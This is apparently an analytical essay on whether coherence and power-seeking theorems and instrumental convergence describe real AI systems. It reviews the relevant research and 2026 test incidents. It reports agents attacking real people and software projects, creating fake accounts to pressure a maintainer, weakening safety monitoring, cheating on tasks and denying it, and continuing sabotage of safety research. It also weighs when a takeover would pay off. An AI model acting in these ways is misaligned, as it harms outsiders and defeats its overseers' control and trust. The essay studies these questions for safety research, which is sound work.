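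Finally, networks have limited computation. Solomonoff induction does not penalise a short program for taking a billion years to run, while a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces. Simulating a universe in which a civilisation evolves is far beyond any network, so Christiano's argument does not apply to today's systems in its original form. The limit is a much weaker reason to rule out scheming, which requires only enough computation for a model to recognise that it is in training and that good behaviour would serve its goal.

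## Coherence theorems and power-seeking theorems

Hutter defined AIXI to maximise expected reward. Nobody writes such a rule into a neural network, but a well-known argument holds that any sufficiently capable AI will act as if it maximises a utility function, however it was built. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent that maximises it chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Other researchers have tried to prove that most agents of this kind would seek power.

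### The axioms and the money pump

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They used four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.
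- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if some utility function *u* represents them. This means that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility, Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*). The continuity axiom lets us assign utilities to outcomes by comparing them with gambles. Suppose an agent finds B exactly as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If we set *u*(A) at 1 and *u*(C) at 0, *u*(B) must be 0.7, so the agent prefers B to an even gamble between A and C, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

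The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that whether advanced AI will act like this therefore depends on whether it will satisfy the axioms. The usual argument that it will is that an agent that violates them can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity, and will pay a penny for any trade it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with A again, three pence poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent has no money left.

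Economists call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, because refusing every trade would have left it with A and all its money. Yudkowsky argues that strong enough optimisation would remove any such loss that people could easily predict, so we should not expect a highly capable AI to suffer one. Garfinkel listed this use of coherence theorems among Yudkowsky's mistakes, but later said he might drop it from the list.

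### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah accepts the mathematics but denies that it predicts anything dangerous. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, he argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it did and 0 to every other history. Yet the robot has no goal in any ordinary sense and no use for power. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour.

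This objection also applies to the money pump. An agent that trades in a circle might value histories that contain circular trades, and consider three pence a fair price for one. Calling its behaviour a loss assumes that it cares about what it has at the end.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on Shah's post that training would remove such preferences, because strategies that go round in circles score lower when a company rewards an AI for later outcomes. He said animals mostly behave as if they rank their desires because they have been under similar pressure. Another commenter answered that this reply adds the premise that the agent cares about outcomes, which needs its own argument. The commenter thought there were good arguments for it, since companies already train AI on the results it achieves.

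Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argued against Shah. An agent that cares about some outcomes, but inconsistently, gets less of what it wants, so there is pressure to make its preferences consistent. The strength of this pressure depends on how much the agent loses by being inconsistent. A coding agent that wastes hours undoing its own work will probably be retrained, while one that describes its favourite colour differently each day loses nothing.

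Shah is right about the theorem. The case for expecting goal-directed AI depends on evidence about how companies train it. The axioms add only that an agent that pursues outcomes consistently will weigh them by probability.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley's objection concerns the first axiom. In *There are no coherence theorems*, written under the name EJT, he argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states what follows from the axioms, but it does not mention dominated strategies or identify any penalty for violating the axioms.

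Suppose an agent prefers £110 to £100 but has no preference between a certain painting and either sum. This lack of preference is not indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the painting and £100 would prefer £110 to the painting. No utility function fits these preferences, because the painting would need the same utility as both sums, and £110 must have more utility than £100.

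Such an agent might swap £110 for the painting and then the painting for £100, which leaves it £10 worse off. But it can avoid this by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once it has given up £110, it either keeps the painting or sells it for at least £110. It therefore never follows a dominated strategy, even though its preferences remain incomplete.

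One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought that critics needed a more compelling case against completeness, and called the title wrong because the cited theorems do exist. Another objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Neither objection establishes the stronger claim that he denied. A better reply is that the agent's rule makes it look more like a utility maximiser than its preferences suggest. After it has chosen the painting over £110, it acts as if the painting were worth at least that much, so someone who watched only this series of trades could not tell it from a utility maximiser.

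The gap could still matter for safety. If an agent has no preference between running for a short time and a long time, even when the longer run offers a little more reward, it has no reason to use resources to prevent its shutdown. Nobody could build a capable agent like this if every capable agent had to have complete preferences.

### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a leading AI conference in 2021, formally analyzes whether an AI that pursues outcomes will seek power. Most later theorems build on this analysis. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward for each state it visits. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward, with later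 rewards discounted by a factor *γ* per step.

In a simple case, an agent can go left, which leads to a single end state such as being switched off, or right, which leads to a choice among three end states. It stays in whichever end state it reaches. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal in three cases out of four. If going right led to a choice among 99 end states, it would be optimal 99% of the time.

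Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E averages over the possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the single end state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The position with three choices has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

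The theorem applies to any reward function, and the rewards need not be independent. It covers every way of reassigning that function's rewards to the states. Suppose the four end states have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these, and the 10 goes to the left-hand state in 6 of them. More generally, if the options on one side include a relabelled copy of those on the other, and the agent can't reach either set another way, at least as many reassignments favour the larger side as favour the smaller.

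Designers often represent shutdown as one state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues prove that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid ending up in any one such state if others are available. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

However, seeking power is not always optimal. In one of their examples, going north keeps more options open than going north-east, with a power of 3/4 against 2/3. But north is a detour for most goals, so it is optimal for only a third of reward functions drawn at random.

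The result has three main assumptions:

- **Optimality.** The agent finds the best possible policy for its reward function.
- **Symmetry.** "Most" reward functions means most reassignments of the rewards, each counted equally.
- **A known environment.** There is a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in and knows what its actions do.

None of these assumptions holds exactly for trained AI systems. Turner and colleagues write that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the reassignments are not equally likely in practice. They conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

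### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced the first assumption, optimality, with "retargetability", which means roughly that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If every setting that leads an agent to outcome set A can be matched with *n* settings that lead it to set B, with no setting used twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A.

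In the Pac-Man example, the possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 assigned in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit does in the other four. The same kind of tendency holds for an agent that picks an outcome at random, and for one that learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward. It does not hold for an agent that always chooses death whatever its settings.

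Turner and Tadepalli think that better training methods make agents more retargetable. Suppose that in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first room holds a key and a later room holds a sword. A learning method that can find both will train an agent to stay for the key or leave for the sword, depending on which earns more. DQN, a method from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make its agent leave. On this view, today's agents may have seemed safe partly because they could not learn the long plans that power-seeking requires.

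The result in this game also depends on what the rewards attach to. Suppose four of the player's five possible first actions are fatal. If rewards attach to where the player ends up, most reward functions favour the one safe action. But if they attach to the first action itself, four out of five favour an action that kills the player, so the same counting argument predicts self-destruction. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful than retargetability over outcomes. That is reasonable, but it means their theorem needs the premise that Shah found missing, which is that the agent cares about outcomes.

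Turner came to think that people had misused the 2021 result. His 2022 objection to treating reward as a network's goal applies here too, and he and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote to their paper that they use "reward function" loosely for what a trained agent wants. In 2023 he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop misleading people into treating optimal policies as a practical guide to what training produces. This criticism applies less to the extension, which concerns the training process as a whole. But the extension's argument needs different rewards to give a highly capable agent different internal goals, and Turner and Tadepalli label that step as speculation.

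### Instrumental convergence without human-like desires

These theorems formalise instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith also relied on. Bostrom reasons that because certain things would help with most goals, most intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Several philosophers have criticised this inference.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because it would take time and might fail. He then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we draw at random. No possible world is more likely than another to satisfy her, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes the others. In a single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if only one of them brings her resources.

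With more options or a series of decisions, Gallow does find three biases:

- **Towards certainty.** Averaging over many uncertain outcomes pulls an act's expected utility towards the middle, so an act with a more predictable result is more likely to come out best (and also more likely to come out worst). In one example with three acts, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%.
- **Towards keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can keep her desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees *a*. Keeping them is better if either of two possible worlds beats the third. If their values come from the same distribution, the chance of that is two thirds.
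- **Towards later choices.** If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, and only the prize matters to her, she waits with a probability of 90%.

The last bias is the same effect as in Turner's theorem, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. All but one of her possible plans begin with roulette, so, other things being equal, she will probably play. He concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

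Gallow assumes that Sia's desires are random. This leaves her with no built-in concern for people, but it also makes her as likely to care about the act of gathering resources as about anything she could do with them. An agent trained to finish long projects would not have such evenly spread desires. It might value resources more often than Sia does, or it might care about people's instructions.

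*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), disputes the bias Gallow finds most plausible, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Both objections concern what rationality requires. Even if both are right, an AI could still protect its goals because training had rewarded it for doing so.

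Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for AI takeover depends on the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Money is useful to nearly everybody, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

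He makes three objections to Turner's theorem. One is that resisting shutdown explains how an AI that wants to disempower people might succeed, but not why it would want to. Another is that a designer could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the theorem's logic, most agents would then go to Dreamland. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that these states are much alike, but in that case the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

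The earlier example with four end states shows how much the count depends on the description:

| What the rewards attach to | Options after going left | Options after going right | Chance that right is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| End states | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| End states, with the left one divided into ten | 10 | 3 | 23% |
| Sequences of two button presses, with three choices for the second | 3 | 3 | 50% |

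(In the last row, the second press does nothing after the agent has gone left, but the agent may still care which button it is.)

Thorstad's remaining objection is that reassigning an agent's values does not show how it will behave. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the values were swapped, but that does not mean he helps her by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more reassignments that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. What matters is how he came to have his values, which for an AI means its training.

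This is the strongest of the three objections, but it doesn't show that training gives AI good values. Part of Thorstad's evidence is that language models understand morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model can understand morality without being motivated by it. The agents at OpenAI that hacked other companies in 2026 could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong.

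In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he doubts that the claim predicts much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, whose particular goals matter less because it could then achieve almost anything.

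### What a probability of takeover would need

Tarsney's exception is important because it describes the agents that people fear most. Suppose an AI gets a share *s* of what it wants by working for people, and a takeover would give it everything with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Takeover has higher expected utility only when *p* is greater than *s*. An AI that gets 90% of what it wants from cooperation needs a chance of success above 90%, while one that gets 10% needs only a chance above 10%. If success is almost certain, even a fairly satisfied AI would try, unless it also cares about what happens to people.

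The theorems supply neither *p* nor *s*. To get from them to a probability of takeover, one would have to estimate at least four things for the systems in question:

1. the chance that they plan towards outcomes, in a stronger sense than fitting some utility function
2. the chance that training gives at least some of them goals that human control would frustrate
3. the chance that taking over then looks better to them than cooperating or waiting
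4. the chance that they succeed despite safeguards and other AI systems

If these chances were 50%, 10%, 30% and 50%, each given the ones before, the probability of takeover would be 0.75%. Raising only the second to 60% would make it 4.5%. Estimating when a takeover might happen would also require a forecast of when systems this capable will exist.

Turner's theorem bears mainly on the third figure, and Gallow's results suggest that it contributes only modestly there unless a system could gain very great power. Counting reward functions would determine the second figure only if training picked goals in the symmetrical way the theorem assumes. Otherwise, the second figure has to be estimated by studying the goals and behaviour of trained systems.

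## Do idealised models describe real AI systems?

Researchers were arguing about how much they could learn about trained systems from idealised models long before anyone had a very capable system to study. In 2018 Richard Ngo called the view that they could learn a great deal "realism about rationality". He asked whether rationality is more like momentum or reproductive fitness. Physicists have exact equations for momentum and can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

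### Momentum or fitness

Ngo thought that people who expect rationality to be like momentum find certain other ideas natural:

- A simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general.
- There is an ideal theory of how to make decisions.
- Human-level AI will very likely be an "agent".
- Any body of evidence justifies one particular degree of confidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
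- Contradictory preferences are a serious fault, even if they do no visible harm.

He was sceptical of these because the intelligence of humans, animals and neural networks is messy, though he did not say that all of them were false. He described telling a friend that he could live with the possibility that some of his moral intuitions contradicted each other. The friend compared this to accepting as an axiom that 51 is prime, and said that such a contradiction would break the thinking of a much larger mind. Ngo answered that a much smarter agent might still be a jumble of parts, as people are.

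By 2020 Ngo had restated his view as a doubt about whether "perfect rationality" is a meaningful concept. One animal can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" does not seem to mean anything. If rationality is similar, we may learn little about the systems people build from a description of a perfect reasoner such as AIXI, even if a good theory of intelligence is possible.

Abram Demski of MIRI agreed that rationality is probably closer to fitness, but denied that this makes theory useless. Biologists have built on the concept of fitness, for example to explain why animals help their relatives. A computer security expert doesn't need an exact model of every attacker, only an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Demski also pointed out that some of MIRI's work was about limited reasoners. Logical induction, for example, assigns probabilities to mathematical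 statements before anyone has proved them, though it still needs an enormous amount of computation. Ngo doubted that starting from an ideal and adapting it to real systems would work if the ideal itself made no sense.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, defended a stronger position. She expects a clean theory of intelligence that accounts for limits on computation, and compares its role to that of complexity theory in cryptography. Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work grows as they get larger. Cryptographers can use it to work out what guarantees they can hope for, but it doesn't provide a design for a secure system, and engineers still have to check that the assumptions hold. A critic replied that better algorithms are often messier. The obvious way to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps, and the methods that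 take about *n*^2.8 and *n*^2.4 steps are increasingly complicated. Kosoy answered that mathematicians can still analyse such methods, or prove why the best ones are hard to find.

Rohin Shah agreed that people could learn more about ideal agents, and partly agreed that this would help them build AI they understood better, but he did not expect the theory to arrive soon enough to affect real systems. He argued that an imprecise theory can guide whatever is built directly on it, but that errors build up over several layers. One commenter objected that engineers can design upper layers to tolerate faults in lower ones, which is why a computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail.

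So far Shah has been right about timing. Companies built today's leading systems by training larger neural networks, without waiting for a theory of ideal agents. Demski's point about confidence has also held up, since METR found in October 2026 that Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Better theory might help rule it out, but nobody has yet shown that a theory of ideal agents would.

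### Whether preferences become consistent

Idealised models also led people to form expectations about capable AI, some of which can now be tested. Yudkowsky's argument from money pumps implies that a more capable AI should have more consistent preferences, whereas Ngo's picture of a smart but jumbled agent implies no such trend.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for the trend in 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". Because answers can depend on which option comes first, they asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each option.

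They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Their method gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and predicts that

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model is expected to choose *x* 84% of the time. The better a utility function predicts answers it was not fitted to, the more consistent the model's preferences are.

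Larger models did better on several measures of consistency:

- **Cycles.** In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced the circular preferences that a money pump exploits. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce them 25% of the time.
- **Gambles.** The utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, as the expected utility theorem requires.
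- **Means and ends.** Models increasingly valued a situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good result. This effect disappeared when the team replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.
- **Free choices.** When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

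One result points the other way. The team asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, and found that larger models' answers increasingly fitted a hyperbolic curve. An agent that discounts the future this way can make plans and later abandon them. Suppose it divides any sum by 1 + 0.25 × the number of months it must wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in a month (worth $960 to it now). But it also prefers $1,200 in 13 months (worth $282) to $1,000 in 12 months (worth $250), so after a year it will change its mind and take the $1,000. People are known to be inconsistent in this way, but an ideal agent with a fixed utility function over outcomes would not normally be.

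The findings on power were mixed too. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI non-coercive power, but this preference did not increase with model size, and larger models were more strongly opposed to coercive power. The larger the model, the more it also disliked outcomes in which its preferences would later be reversed, as the argument for goal preservation implies. However, the team found no sign that current models actively resist such changes.

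There are good reasons to doubt that this method measures values. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that small changes in presentation can considerably change language models' answers to survey questions about values. Forced choice also makes it impossible to test Thornley's objection about incomplete preferences, because a model with no preference still has to pick a letter. A model that splits its answers evenly may be indifferent or may have no preference, and finding out which would require improving one option slightly, as in Thornley's example of the painting.

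Consistent answers could also come from imitation. People broadly agree that certain things are better than others, and a larger model may reproduce that shared ranking with fewer mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more similar as the models get larger, and suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. The prediction of growing consistency held up well, apart from discounting, but we would expect the same result if models were learning the ranking from human text. The study does not show that money pumps or anything like them produced the trend.

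### Whether errors are systematic or erratic

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher now at Anthropic, made a rival prediction in 2023. He proposed the "hot mess" theory, that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. His evidence was a survey in which some people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Those judged more intelligent were judged less coherent.

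He later helped test the idea on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias, and one that picks a different wrong answer each time has mostly variance. The team calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They were concerned that a system competently pursuing the wrong goal would make systematic errors, while a "hot mess" would fail in ways more like industrial accidents.

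They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Because harder questions take longer, the team also compared attempts at the same question. Those longer than the median were still more erratic, although about as accurate on average.

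The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and slightly more erratic on the hardest, but the second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the team trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

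*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the LessWrong writer RobertM, objects that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or rose with model size. For Gemma 3, another family of open models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. RobertM also objects that the measure would rate a rock as perfectly coherent because its behaviour never varies, while a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent despite making almost no mistakes.

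A simple example supports him. Suppose a model passes a software test with probability *p*, and the target is always to pass. The average squared error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so variance is a fraction *p* of the error. A model that never passes has an error-incoherence of 0%, and one that passes 99 times in 100 has 99%. A model can therefore become more "incoherent" just by getting better. This does not explain the result about length, though, because the longer and shorter attempts had similar scores.

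A member of the team accepted some of the criticism, including that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". Separately, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not determine the conclusion, and *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that one number covers failures with different causes and remedies.

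Erratic errors can often be fixed, too. The team averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number averaged. If variance makes up half of a model's error, averaging 32 answers reduces it to about 3% of the error that remains. An agent can't average its actions, since it usually can't undo one and try again, but it can check its work before acting. Companies are also training models to complete longer tasks, and METR's time horizons could only have grown as they have if models had become better at keeping to a task.

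The two studies don't contradict each other, because someone can have a stable ranking of outcomes and still make erratic mistakes in pursuing them. One commenter on RobertM's post gave the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees, in that its parts work together less well, but can do far more. The evidence on errors doesn't clearly favour either prediction. The hot mess theory was right that long tasks produce erratic failures, but the evidence that greater intelligence does so is weak. The idealised model leaves out such failures, which is a real defect in a description of current systems.

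Hägele and colleagues also mention systematic errors that arise when training rewards the wrong thing. Their experiments were not designed to find such errors, since the tasks had correct answers and the models' training did not have this flaw. If training does have it, they expect these errors to dominate as models get better at everything else.

### Understanding values and acting on them

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that language models had already undermined part of the older case for alarm about AI. GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett thought MIRI's researchers had expected a system that could do this to be very hard to build, at least before superintelligence. If companies can build one by training a language model, part of the alignment problem is easier than MIRI thought. He did not claim that MIRI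 had predicted a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

Yudkowsky and others replied that their warnings had been about motivation. They had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want, and thought the hard part would be getting it to care. The title of Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", shows that this argument predates GPT-4. AIXI also separates knowledge from motivation. It would learn human values as it learns any other fact and would use them only to get reward.

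The idealised model therefore predicted that AI would understand human values, so evidence that it does should not count against the model. But Barnett has a reasonable point about timing. If systems understand human values before they become dangerous, developers can use them to check other systems' behaviour during training, which was not possible when MIRI's researchers wrote their early warnings. However, a system that judges ordinary cases well could still fail on the unusual ones that a powerful optimiser might find.

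Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain more generally that critics have no standard argument to answer. One reader objected that they were accepting only empirical evidence. Their complaint is partly justified here, because if poor understanding would have been evidence of danger, good understanding must be at least slight evidence of safety. Suppose someone in 2010 thought good understanding was 90% likely if alignment was going to be easy and 70% likely if it was going to be hard. If they initially thought easy and hard equally likely, seeing good understanding should raise their probability of easy alignment only from 50% to 56%. Someone who thought good understanding equally likely in both cases should not change their mind at all.

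The rival view from machine learning is that training on human text and feedback gives a model roughly human motives as well as understanding. Testing this view means comparing what a model says is right with what it does. Mazeika and colleagues found a gap between the two in GPT-4o. The model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly, but its choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Those choices were forced and hypothetical, so the events of summer 2026 provided a better test.

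### Agents that attacked outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new AI models. In July 2026 it was giving agents a hacking puzzle that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off some safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), which leaves one case in the 79 runs with other models.

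In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Some observers blamed the test conditions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet, and Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the models had internet access and their safeguards were off. Newport makes a similar argument in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* about the OpenAI agents that hacked other companies that summer, calling the experiments reckless and noting that millions of developers use such agents with few problems. Such conditions explain why an attack was possible, but not why Mythos 5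 attacked in nine runs and not in the other 34.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated too, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies, though less prominently. AISI adds that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

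These results support MIRI's reply to Barnett, because Mythos 5 could recognise the harm and attacked anyway. But they do not fit the idealised model well. Suppose an agent values solving the puzzle at 1 and harming a real person at −10. It should attack only if it thinks the chance that the person is real is below 10%. Being told that the person is real should push that chance far above 10% and stop the attacks. Since the attacks continued, either Mythos 5 gave very little weight to harming people, or its stated beliefs did not determine its actions. Its invalid reasons suggest the latter at least some of the time. An ideal agent forms its beliefs from the evidence and then chooses the best action, whereas Mythos 5 seemed to choose an action first and then look for reasons to justify it.

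In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases that raise the same question. In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Two explanations fit most of this behaviour. The first is goal-directed power-seeking. An agent pursuing a task has a reason to gain access, deceive people and remove obstacles, whatever the task is. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and proponents of that theory predicted it many years before such agents existed. The second is that training taught the agents to persist. If a company rewards a model for solving thousands of puzzles and seldom penalises how it solves them, the model may learn to try everything and to treat any obstacle as part of the puzzle. This explanation doesn't require the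 model to have a goal beyond the current task or to value power for its own sake.

Cheating is evidence for the training explanation. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Machine learning researchers had expected something like this because a 2024 Anthropic experiment had shown that a model rewarded for small tricks sometimes goes on to tamper with its own reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also predict, based on AIXI, that agents will interfere with how they are scored, but they predict long-term control of the reward, which goes much further than cheating on one task.

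AISI has also tested whether models sabotage research on AI safety. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 started sabotage spontaneously, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. A model that has learned to carry on with whatever it is doing would mostly continue sabotage rather than start it, while an agent with a lasting aim of escaping human control would have a reason to do both, unless it suspected a test. AISI could not rule out that the models behaved better because they knew they were being evaluated.

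The same doubt applies to the newest evidence. In AISI's recreated scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. If training explains it, over-persistence looks more likely and easier to correct, but if awareness explains it, the models may still attack when they think nobody is testing them.

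For now the training explanation has done better, because it made more specific predictions. Instrumental convergence correctly predicted the kind of behaviour, but not how often it would occur or in which systems. The training explanation predicts that the behaviour will be most common on tasks where a computer grades only the result, and will vary between models with different training. Both predictions are consistent with what has happened so far, although differences between models could have other causes. But an agent that tricks people because it learned never to give up could do as much damage as one that seeks power.

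Researchers could separate the two explanations more clearly by giving an agent the chance to obtain something, such as extra computing power or a password, that is useless for its current task but would help with many later ones. An agent with longer-term goals would have a reason to take it, while one that was only over-persistent would have little. The result would be convincing only if the agent did not realise it was in an experiment.
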